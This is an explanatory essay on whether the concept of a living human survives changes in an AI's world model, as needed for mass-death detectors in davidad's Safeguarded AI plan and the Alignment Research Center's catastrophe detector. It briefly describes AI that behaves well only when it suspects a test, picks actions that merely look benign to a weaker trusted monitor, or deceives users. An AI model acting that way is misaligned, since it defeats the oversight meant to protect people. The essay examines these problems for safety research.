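# Whether "a living human" stays well defined when an AI changes its model of the world

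## Why a detector of mass death needs the concept of a living human

Some proposals for AI safety rely on a detector of mass death, a procedure that takes a predicted or actual course of events and determines whether a great many people die in it. The hope is to run it on a very capable AI's plans before anyone carries them out, and to discard any plan whose predicted consequences trigger it. To count deaths, the detector has to tell living humans from dead ones. Doctors can usually do this without difficulty by examining people, but the detector has to use an AI's internal description of them, which might not contain hearts, brains or even persons as separate items. Whether "a living human" keeps its meaning in that description depends partly on how AI systems represent the world and partly on the older question of what being alive consists of.

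### From organs to molecules

A world model is the internal description of the world that an AI uses to predict what will happen. The model's ontology is the kinds of things and properties that make up this description.

An AI trained on medical records might describe Anna, a woman asleep in a hospital bed, by a few dozen quantities, such as her heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and the electrical activity in her brain. Its ontology consists of organs and their states, and a programmer can use these terms to write a serviceable rule that counts Anna as dead if her heart, lungs and brain have all stopped for good. The rule still works if a fever changes the value of one quantity, or if the laboratory adds a new quantity by measuring her kidney function.

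Now suppose a different model replaces this one because it predicts better. The new model tracks the positions and motions of molecules and the bonds between them. Replacing one ontology with another in this way is called an ontology shift. Anna has not changed, but nothing in the new model is labelled "heart". The model represents her as roughly 10²⁷ molecules, most of them water, and her heart is a portion of these moving together. The programmer's rule refers to quantities that no longer exist in the model.

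The result then depends on how the detector happens to be programmed to handle missing quantities. If it treats a missing heartbeat as a stopped one, it reports that everybody is dead under every plan, and its users will switch it off. If it treats missing quantities as normal, it approves a plan that kills everyone. Neither failure comes from a hard question about death, because Anna is as clear a case of a living human as there is.

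### A property between all of ethics and bare survival

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, made this problem central to his proposal for safe AI in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). In outline, people and AI systems together build a world model that humans can understand, state in the model's language the conditions that any plan must meet, and then act on a plan only if an algorithm can prove that it meets them. The proposal depends on several hypotheses, including the one relevant here, which he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

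The hypothesis is that finite trajectories (possible courses of events in the world model, from a start to a finish) have features f₁, …, fₙ, each understandable to humans and taking a value in (−∞, 0], with two properties. First, if all the features are near 0, existential safety (roughly, the survival of humanity and its prospects) is highly probable. Second, bringing them all to 0 is feasible with high probability, using technology within scientific reach. A feature at 0 means that nothing has gone wrong in that respect. The hypothesis is called "deontic" because the features work as prohibitions, so nobody has to write down what a good future looks like.

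Davidad expects a single property Q of trajectories to do most of this work, and he places it in a chain of implications:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't Kill Everyone

CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, the values that humanity would arrive at if it knew more and thought longer. A world that satisfies all of these values also satisfies Q, which requires far less. Any world that satisfies Q contains no extermination, though Q may require more than that. Davidad's candidate for Q builds on "boundaries", a formal notion of where an agent ends and its surroundings begin.

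For a trajectory τ, let D(τ) be the number of people alive at its start and dead at its end. The simplest feature against mass death would be f(τ) = −D(τ). Since people also die when no AI does anything, a better version counts only the excess deaths, f(τ) = −max(0, D(τ) − D(τ₀)), where τ₀ is the trajectory without the AI's intervention. (Davidad adds a similar correction in a footnote, under which only the effects of the AI's own actions on the features would count during an initial period.) Everything in this formula except D is arithmetic. Computing D requires the concept of a living human, because one has to determine, in the world model's vocabulary, whether each person is alive at each moment.

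Even if Q were defined only in terms of boundaries and never mentioned life, someone would still have to establish that Q implies Don't Kill Everyone, and a formal proof of that needs both statements in the same language. A defender might settle for less than proof. Davidad grants that people would gain confidence in a formal specification through some informal process, such as inspecting the trajectories that satisfy it. The inspectors would then have to judge in which trajectories people stay alive, so they would need the model's output in a form in which they can recognise a living person.

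In an exchange with davidad, a critic expected that some AI policies would do terrible things while scoring well on any formal measure of safety. Davidad replied that closing such gaps seems to depend on people finding natural abstractions that are defined within a formal world model and reliably identify the worst outcomes, if not all bad ones. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different learners would form because the world is organised that way. The theory of natural latents tries to make this idea exact. Because the abstractions must be relative to formal world models, it isn't enough that people share a concept of death.

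If this plan worked as intended, an ontology shift would be less disruptive than Anna's. In a 2023 plain-language account of the plan, which davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie describe a model with many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, each with its own laws. The model needs the chemical scale when a robot runs a chemistry experiment in a room, but generally not otherwise, and nobody has the computing power to simulate the whole room molecule by molecule. Such a model keeps the organ description alongside the molecular one. Even so, davidad lists the gap between the ontology that humans understand and the one that a machine learns as a research problem. He also expects that people will have to "rebase" their stated preferences whenever the causal model beneath them changes. In software development, rebasing means taking changes written for one version of a program and reapplying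 them to a newer one. This often goes smoothly, but it sometimes produces conflicts that only a person can resolve.

### Where the plan stands in 2026

The proposal grew into a government programme, which has since turned to other work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives the budget as £59m on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of early 2024 had two aims: to show that frontier AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The programme changed course because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely. Davidad had given the first reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), writing that every frontier model of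 the preceding year had exceeded his expectations. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that he has since handed the programme to Ammann and stayed on as technical advisor.

The programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems, and ARIA is spending £22m on eight projects in cybersecurity. Ammann still wants one part of the older ambition, a "meta-ontology", which is a common framework in which scientists can express and combine models of very different kinds. Scientists could use it to state a property such as Q, but they would still have to work out how to define Q.

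Davidad's expectations have changed more than the programme has. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad report that he now thinks it unlikely that large language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone, although he calls the remaining risk of 5–8% unacceptable. His reason appears in his debate with Gabriel Alfour, *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, where he argues that frontier models grasped the natural abstraction of goodness itself somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour denies that humans or language models have discovered any such abstraction. Vendrov, an outside reader who had considered davidad's earlier plan one of the most complete available, found the new position strange and thought it had been discussed too little.

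A detector of mass death would still be useful if davidad is right, even though a system that has grasped goodness has presumably also grasped killing. In the dialogue with Vals, davidad distinguishes learning an abstraction from acting on it robustly under adversarial pressure, and he tells Alfour that language models still often try to deceive their users. As long as that gap exists, the detector can provide a check that does not depend on the AI's goodwill, and for that it needs its own concept of a living human.

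### The catastrophe detector

The other proposal does not need a human-readable model of the whole world. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, describes an AI engineering assistant M that takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the action would result in large-scale harm and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from some distribution D of inputs.

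The group wants to estimate this probability without finding a catastrophic input. Ordinary testing looks for such inputs, so an AI will pass if it misbehaves only once in a trillion cases, or if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Analyzing the network's structure might still reveal the danger. Suppose C fires only when an action is extreme in 20 specific directions at once, and for each direction a feature inside M produces the extreme value with probability 1/100. If we treat the features as independent, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

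All of this assumes we have C, which must have two properties. It must have a reasonable chance of catching everything M outputs that people would consider a catastrophe, and it must be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers it. These properties are in tension, since a detector that always fires has only the first and one that never fires has only the second. The rule about Anna failed in both of these ways.

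The Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to construct such a detector. Its default approach is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine each suggested action. People would give this AI every advantage they can, including more time, the chance to question M about each part of the action, experiments of its own, and permission to flag anything it does not understand. This could fail if M is so much more capable that it finds catastrophic actions the weaker AI has no chance of recognising. It could also fail if harmless actions happen to trigger false alarms, as doctored images fool image classifiers, often enough to make the real warnings hard to pick out. The group hopes to tell whether an action looked benign because it was benign or because M chose it for looking benign. It has not made the detector a priority because it considers failure more likely in estimating the probability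 of a catastrophe than in specifying what counts as one.

That ranking is open to some doubt. The group recommends its problem partly because the quantity is mathematically well defined, unlike an older problem of its own in which an AI guards a diamond and researchers must predict an informal concept, "diamond". But the probability is well defined only once C is given, and if C has to recognise mass death, it relies on the concept of "a living human", which is as informal as "diamond". C can be split into two steps, and the concept is needed in the second. First, a world model takes the action M(x) and predicts a trajectory. Then a detector, in the narrower sense, checks whether the trajectory contains a catastrophe. The weaker AI may carry out both steps inside one network, with no boundary that an engineer can identify, but the detector still has to work in whatever ontology the world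 model uses.

### Why mass death is the target

Both proposals address more than death. Davidad also wants Q to guarantee some minimum of good things, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources for their previous standard of living, and the Alignment Research Center's detector covers large-scale harm in general. There is still a strong case for starting with mass death.

Death is a physical change to a body that happens at a particular place within a fairly short time, and a plan that kills billions must rearrange a great deal of matter. Loss of autonomy has no specific place or time, and loss of meaning is even more diffuse. For example, a person who lets an AI manage her money, then her appointments, then her friendships may at some point have lost control of her life, but it did not happen at any particular hour, and she may insist that she has gained freedom.

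A detector of mass death does not need an exact count, because mass death involves so many people. The Alignment Research Center gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe, and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as an example of something undesirable but not catastrophic. A detector can be wrong about many individual people and still tell these two apart.

A ban on mass death should also be easier to agree on. Davidad's plan requires many parties to bargain over what the AI must not do. Kolly and Segerie doubt that countries, religions and companies would find this easy, but they report a hope that most parties would put humanity's survival first. Political questions lack this common ground. When Alfour asked which constitutions are strictly better than others, davidad replied that the question was too vague, since constitutions by their nature need people's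 endorsement. That objection doesn't apply to asking whether a city's population is dead.

A detector of mass death can miss other terrible outcomes, such as a future in which everyone is alive but imprisoned. Davidad's answer is that the target only has to work for a limited time. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of specifying value. Kolly and Segerie accept relying on such a target for a few weeks but think relying on it for decades could be risky.

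They also repeat his analogy that one can protect a listener's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The analogy illustrates well the claim that safety may need much less than a theory of value. Sound pressure kept its meaning when physicists began to treat air as molecules instead of a continuous fluid, because they could define pressure by the impacts of molecules on a surface. The 80-decibel limit therefore survived that ontology shift unchanged. Nobody has yet supplied the comparable definition of "alive" that a detector of mass death needs.

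### What "well defined" can mean

Arguments about whether "alive" is well defined tend to confuse three requirements, which are easier to distinguish after separating clear cases from borderline ones. A case is clear if every serious criterion for being alive gives the same result. Anna is a clear case, and so is a skeleton. A case is borderline if the criteria give different results, as with a patient whose whole brain has permanently stopped working but whose heart still beats with the help of a ventilator.

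A rule is correct if it sorts the clear cases the same way all the criteria do. It is complete if it sorts every case, including borderline ones. It is stable if it sorts cases the same way before and after an ontology shift.

None of these guarantees the others. The rule "everyone is always alive" is complete and stable, but it is worthless because it is incorrect. The organ rule for Anna was correct but not stable. A legislature can make a rule complete by ruling on each disputed kind of case, but this does not help an AI find the people in a cloud of molecules.

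Completeness is hard to reach at both ends of life. Alfour and davidad disagree about when abortion becomes a grave matter. Davidad gives abortion extremely severe moral weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour objects that most babies would not survive without their parents either, and he doubts that a machine able to incubate a three-month fetus would change the moral question much. Davidad thinks incubation technology does change it. They are discussing moral weight, not how to count humans, but a detector that counts humans has to start counting at some point in development. If that point is viability, it will shift as incubation technology changes.

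Full stability is too strict a requirement. Let π(n) be the organ-level description of a molecular state n, let r be the old rule and let r′ be the new one. Full stability requires that r′(n) = r(π(n)) for every n that has an organ-level description. Now take two patients with no heartbeat, no breathing and no brain activity. The organ model describes them identically, so r gives them the same verdict. But they may differ greatly in the molecular model, where one patient's cells are intact and the heart would restart, while the other's have decayed. Full stability forbids r′ to use that difference, so r′ would keep the old rule's meaning but also its inability to tell the two patients apart.

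So the reasonable demand is that "a living human" stay stable on clear cases. A detector of mass death needs both this stability and correctness. It doesn't need to settle every case, as long as the borderline cases stay few and no AI has a reason to move people into them.

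## When a concept can be carried from one world model to another

Even stability on clear cases requires some procedure for applying an old rule in a new world model. The standard example is diamond, which is much simpler than a human being. Suppose programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of, and they want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the AI's world model, every atom is an object with a type number, and carbon's number is 6. The programmers therefore write a rule that counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects, and they build the AI to maximize that count.

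Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its best model now consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, and no object in it has type 6. A chemist would repair the rule at once by looking for nuclei with six protons and electrons shared by neighbouring atoms, but the program lacks the common sense to do this. If it applies the rule literally, it finds no diamond in any plan and has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The programmers might try to prevent this by allowing only models built from indivisible atoms, but then the AI would have to explain nuclear experiments using only those atoms. The simplest explanation could be a giant computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the output to the AI's sensors. The AI would then try to make diamond in the imaginary world around that computer.

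The chemist's repair also raises the new question of whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. A model with neutrons distinguishes carbon-14 from ordinary carbon-12, which forms the same bonds but has two fewer neutrons and does not decay slowly into nitrogen as carbon-14 does. An ontology shift is likely to add a few puzzling cases of "alive" in the same way.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) traces the general statement of the problem to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his version, an AI should keep aiming at the same facts in the outside world while its model of that world changes.

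### A map from the new model to the old

According to Pärnpuu, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was the first paper to define the problem, and it also proposes a way to make such repairs automatically. De Blanc first considers having programmers define an AI's goal by its sensor readings, which keep their format when the model changes. He rejects this because a reading is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about. The objection is serious for a detector of mass death, since a rule that reads heart monitors would still apply after any ontology shift, but monitors playing old recordings would also satisfy it.

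His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, and it then produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. A matrix A gives the probability of each reading given the new state. O₀ is the old ontology, O₁ is the new one, and the utility function U assigns a value to each state of O₀.

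De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The direction may seem backwards, but U has values only for old states, so each new state needs an old state to look up. The map is stochastic, which means that φ assigns to each new state j a probability φᵢⱼ for every old state i. Composing U with φ then gives the new state the value

(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

The same composition works for a detector. If r is the old rule, which outputs 1 for alive and 0 for dead, r∘φ gives the probability that the old rule would count the person as alive. The function π, which assigned an organ-level description to each molecular state, is the special case of φ in which every probability is 0 or 1.

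Choosing φ is the difficult part. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on whether both contain something labelled "heart". If the models are identical except for their labels, φ should match up their states, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. To measure closeness, he introduces a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. He then borrows bisimulation from computer science, which here means that each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x on a new state, one translates the state into the old ontology with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates back with φ⁻¹. The result should match the new model's direct prediction.

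The mismatch is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)). It is 0 when the distributions P and Q are the same, and it grows large when Q gives a low probability to things that are common under P. De Blanc's program searches for the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the divergences of the matrices' columns. The first two terms compare predictions about states, and the last two compare predictions about sensor readings. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the sensor terms that does not fit the dimensions of the matrices. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

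He tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's old model of the corridor has four places in a row, and its new model has five. The agent can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which improves a random starting guess in small steps, ten times and kept the best result. The resulting map sends the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It sends the second place to the old second place, the fourth to the old third, and the middle place to the old second and third places with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. Composing the goal with this map gives the right end a value of 1 and every other place a value of 0, so the agent goes to the right end, as one would want.

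The right end of the corridor is easy to recognise because it has its own sensor reading and moving right from it changes nothing. A goal of standing in the old third place would carry over less clearly. The same map would give the new fourth place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of 0.496, which is a reasonable answer, though nothing about the corridor makes it the correct one.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and admits that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. It could not handle a molecular model of Anna, the sleeping patient, because even if each of her 10²⁷ molecules could be in only two states, φ would need 2 to the power of 10²⁷ columns. The two models must also share the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. The search also always returns a map, because it looks for the least bad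 one. If the new model contains nothing like what the old goal was about, φ still matches the goal to something, and the AI pursues that instead. A large remaining mismatch could be a warning, but de Blanc sets no threshold for it, and a new model that predicts better than the old one will always leave some mismatch.

### Concepts that any adequate successor must contain

De Blanc's method needs both models from the start. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask what properties an old concept must have to guarantee that it can be translated into a new model whose contents are not yet known.

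The theorem concerns latent variables, which are quantities in a model that explain the observations but are not directly observed themselves. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as measurements of a gas at different places. The old model explains them with a latent Λ, and the new model with a latent Λ′, which may look nothing like Λ.

The theorem makes two assumptions. One is agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. The other is mediation, which requires each model's latent to account for everything that the two observations have in common. Formally, the observations are independent once the latent is known:

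P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

and likewise for Λ′. The rolls of a die with an unknown bias are an example. Early rolls help to predict later ones, but they stop helping for anyone who already knows the bias.

Redundancy makes the difference. A latent is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which one can tell from any small patch of a picture of it. A latent that has both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The theorem states that, under the two assumptions, Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Λ′, whatever Λ′ is, if and only if Λ is natural.

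To see why this is sufficient, we can fix a value of the new latent, Λ′. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So fixing Λ′ also fixes Λ, which means Λ is a function of Λ′.

Redundancy is also necessary, because the new model's latent could be X₁ itself. Once X₁ is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, so the two observations are trivially independent given X₁. The same reasoning applies to X₂. A guarantee that covers every permitted latent must cover both of these, so Λ must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

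Temperature is the standard example. De Blanc used it to introduce the problem, describing an AI that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature and whose model of physics then changes from classical to quantum. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives almost exactly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of chunks that are far enough apart are almost independent. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and any later theory of physics that explains what the chunks have in common has to determine it.

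Real cases are only approximate, so the theorem comes with an error bound. It measures how far Λ′ falls short of fixing Λ by the conditional entropy H(Λ | Λ′), the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains when Λ′ is known. If the new latent mediates with an error of at most ε_med, and each observation determines the old latent to within ε_red, then

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which in effect records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The median is nearly redundant, because the same side usually comes up more often in both batches. Predicting the first batch's median from the second batch leaves an average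 uncertainty of 0.058 bits, almost all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for complete uncertainty between two outcomes.

The median in this example does not mediate, because knowing that most flips in the first batch were heads does not account for everything the batches have in common. A coin that gave 900 heads the first time, for instance, will probably give about 900 again. The bias still determines the median, because translation in that direction only requires the old concept to be redundant, meaning that either batch alone is enough to reveal it. Likewise, "alive" could pass into a new model without explaining everything that two examinations of a patient have in common, if each examination alone were enough to reveal it. In brain death, however, an examination of the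 heart and one of the brain suggest different answers.

The proof also suggests a way to translate the concept. One can use the new model to predict the observation X₁ from a given state, then apply the old rule f₁ to the prediction. For Anna, one would compute from the molecules what a stethoscope on her chest would pick up. This works only if nobody interferes with the observation. If a plan involves hiding a small loudspeaker under the stethoscope, the sound the stethoscope picks up and the electrical activity in her brain no longer determine the same thing, and the guarantee no longer holds.

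### What the theorem leaves open

The two models need to agree only about the two chosen observations. The new model can still predict other things better, which is usually why it replaces the old one. An organ model and a molecular model can give the same probabilities for Anna's pulse at noon and at one o'clock while disagreeing about how a new drug will affect her. But an AI's plans might create conditions that no doctor has ever encountered, and the organ model could then be wrong even about her pulse.

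The theorem also does not establish which word names which latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. There are many ways to choose a pair of observations of a person's body, and different pairs may have different natural latents, or none. The new model may therefore determine a natural latent of Anna's body that is not what people mean by "alive".

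The error bound also limits only an average, which makes it weak for rare conditions such as "mass death". If a yes-or-no condition holds in one case out of a million, the total uncertainty about it is only about 0.00002 bits, so even a new latent with no connection to the condition would satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. "This person is alive" doesn't have this problem, because both answers are common. It is therefore safer to translate the concept of a living human and then count living humans than to translate the concept of a catastrophe directly.

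### Three outcomes for an old concept

A concept from the old model may correspond to one concept in the new model, split into several, or have no counterpart.

Norton (2017) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that whether a concept carries over depends on how closely packed the possible referents of a word are. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5 grams. We can conclude that there are ten coins, despite the small error in the weights, because there can't be 10.2. Fractions are packed much more densely. Both 22/7 and 355/113 are good approximations to π, but they are different numbers, so a slight change in the description picks out a different fraction. When the possible referents are far apart, a word can keep its referent through a large change of theory because there is no better candidate nearby.

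By this standard, the meaning of "alive" looks fairly vulnerable to change, since several precise definitions are close together. A person might be dead when her circulation permanently stops, or when her whole brain permanently stops working, and a small change in medical theory could move the word from one definition to the other. But these definitions classify Anna and almost everybody else the same way, so the move would affect very few cases.

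The best-known example of one concept splitting into two comes from physics. In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass m is the same for every observer, but momentum is velocity times the relativistic mass m/√(1 − v²/c²), which increases with the body's speed v. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn concluded, in a passage that Norton quotes, that the two theories' words for mass have different physical referents. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) instead holds that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant, and that their word "partially referred" to both.

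This indeterminacy did not make Newtonian engineers' calculations unreliable. An airliner's proper and relativistic masses differ by less than one part in a trillion. But a particle at 87% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass about double its proper mass, so "What is its mass?" has two very different answers. Slow bodies are therefore clear cases of Newtonian mass, and fast particles are borderline cases. Papineau (1996) similarly argues that the meanings of scientific terms in general are imprecise, but that this does not normally matter.

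Physicists eventually settled on one use of the word "mass". Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass had been falling out of use for fifteen years, and that its opponents simply call proper mass "mass". He attributes the change to the practice of particle physicists and to a series of journal articles that argued over which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners. No experiment could have decided that argument, because both sides agreed about how particles behave.

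Joseph LaPorte argues that this sort of choice is common in science. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* he claims that the sentence "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists refined the words to make it true. He opposes the causal theory of reference, on which people name a kind by pointing at samples and scientists later discover what the samples have in common. As LaPorte describes it, that theory implies that a word can keep its referent while theories change. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts whales with jade. Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but when jade turned out to be two different minerals, nobody pressed the public to change how it used the word.

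If LaPorte is right, an AI that learned everything about a body could still lack an answer to whether the person is alive. If the old concept has split, someone has to choose between its successors. The AI's designers could accidentally leave this choice to the AI, for instance by having it adopt whichever successor most improves its predictions. That would be a poor way to choose, because the choice determines whom the detector protects. LaPorte's argument gives much less reason to worry about clear cases, since biologists had no freedom to decide whether a herring is a fish, even if they may have had some with whales.

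Sometimes nothing corresponds to the old concept. Pärnpuu imagines an AI whose goal is to find his sister, though he has no sister. This outcome can be hard to tell from the others, and philosophers' theories of reference tend to err in opposite directions. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that if a word refers to whatever fits its description, it loses its referent too easily when the scientific theory that uses it changes. Critics of the causal theory complain that it leaves hardly any word that could fail to refer.

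"Alive" could fail to carry over to a new world model only under some definitions. Suppose a physician in 1750 defined a living person as one who possesses a vital force. Nothing in modern biology corresponds to that force, so a detector built on his definition would classify nobody as alive. Yet the physician could tell his living patients from his dead ones, because in practice he checked for breath, pulse and warmth. A detector is more likely to keep working after an ontology shift if it relies on how people apply the word rather than on their theory of what it means.

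### Would an AI that thinks in quantum fields contain human concepts?

All this assumes that we can find the successor concepts inside the AI's model. Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely that is. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth interprets this as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same concepts. Wentworth accepts the hypothesis but gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

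Wentworth considers the stakes very high. If human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's world model, an AI built to keep humans around would keep whatever fits its own concept of "humans". It might replace people with something easier to maintain that no person would call human. A detector based on the same concept would count the replacements as living humans and report no deaths.

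Yudkowsky takes a milder position in the discussion below the post than in his earlier statement. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since he expects some overlap with human concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap for concepts about actions, and least for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. "Easy to understand" is reflective because what is easy depends on who has to understand it. He considers human values heavily reflective too. He also suspects that the larger disagreement is over whether machine learning can reliably make an AI pursue any intended goal, even where a good translation exists.

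Yudkowsky does not say where "a living human" falls on this scale, but clear cases seem to belong near the electrons. Whether Anna is alive greatly affects what her body will do next, no matter who is making the prediction. Borderline cases may be more like marriage. One commenter proposed marriage as an example of a concept that isn't reflective, but another objected that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married while other people say they had. Whether a patient counts as alive when their brain has stopped but their heart still beats may likewise depend on whose rules one applies.

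Wentworth illustrates how translation could fail with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people in a sense, because it simulates every field that makes them up, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. Anyone giving it an instruction about people would have to specify them in terms of fields. A commenter objects that such an AI could surely construct human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without thinking about relativity. Wentworth, who says he is playing devil's advocate, asks why it would bother when it could pass an exam by simulating the grader and producing whatever marks on paper lead to a high score.

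The natural latents theorem does not settle this. A full description of the fields accounts for whatever two examinations of Anna have in common, so if each examination reveals that she is alive, then "alive" is a function of the fields. But the theorem does not limit how complicated that function is. Wentworth explains that on Yudkowsky's view, the likely problem is that a translation exists but is very long. The longer the translation, the more precisely the builders have to convey it to the AI.

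One way to avoid the translation might be to have the AI predict how a person would answer "Is this patient alive?", whatever concepts it uses to do so. Another commenter replied that this works only while there is a person whose answers can correct the AI. During training, an AI that models fields might learn to predict the sound waves in the part of a room where a philosopher is talking, and it would match his opinions perfectly. After he leaves, it may go on predicting the sound there, which is no longer anybody's opinion. This is a serious problem for a detector of mass death, because nobody is left to ask in the futures it most needs to recognise. It would have to predict what people living now would say about a description of such a future, and somebody would have to produce that description in terms they understand.

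Few people expect an AI to simulate the world field by field, mainly because it would take too many resources. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis made the same argument in reply to a later critique, *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). The defender granted that a system could reason correctly at the lowest level without using natural abstractions, but estimated that this might take exponentially more computing power or data. The defender therefore concluded that nearly all highly capable systems would use natural abstractions in practice.

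*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. They need similar senses, since a system with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept "blue". They also need similar surroundings, similar limits on memory and computing power, and similar goals. The paper supports the point about goals with a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white at random. Two programs observe this same world under the same limits but have different goals. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. If it has to be short, it will probably contain the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other scores points for a white rim around a black square, so it will have the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead.

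The defender accepted that the systems' surroundings must be similar, but not that their goals must be. If highly capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Weaker systems might each use only some of the natural abstractions, which would explain much of the variety the critic points to.

The pixel game is a poor test because its pixels are random and independent of one another, so there is nothing for a natural latent to capture. The only structure comes from the scoring rule. In a human body, the state of one part carries information about the others. Someone who finds that Anna is breathing can be nearly certain, without checking, that her heart is beating and her skin is warm. An AI that has to predict any of these from the others has a reason to represent what connects them, whatever its goals are.

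## Whether a molecular description still contains the difference between alive and dead

Anna's breath, heartbeat and warm skin go together because she is alive. This connection is harder to describe in a molecular model. No molecule in her body is alive. A minute after she died, her body would still contain nearly all the same molecules in almost the same arrangement, so a list of ingredients would not distinguish the dead body from the living one. Whatever corresponds to "alive" in such a model must be some pattern in how the molecules change together. Biologists have not agreed on what that pattern is.

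### Thousands of definitions

There is no agreed definition of life. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) collects 135 published definitions, the oldest from 1855, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* puts the total at perhaps thousands. The encyclopedia also shows that the usual criteria fit some nonliving things, since geological formations are organised and fire processes energy. NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", might include viruses and exclude mules, which are normally sterile.

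Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025), in *What Lives?*, tried to map the disagreement. They asked hand-picked researchers, mainly from biology, computer science, physics and engineering, to define life in about three sentences, and collected 68 definitions. Three large language models each scored the agreement between every pair of definitions six times, from −1 for incompatible to 1 for aligned. The team averaged each pair's 18 scores and grouped the definitions by similarity.

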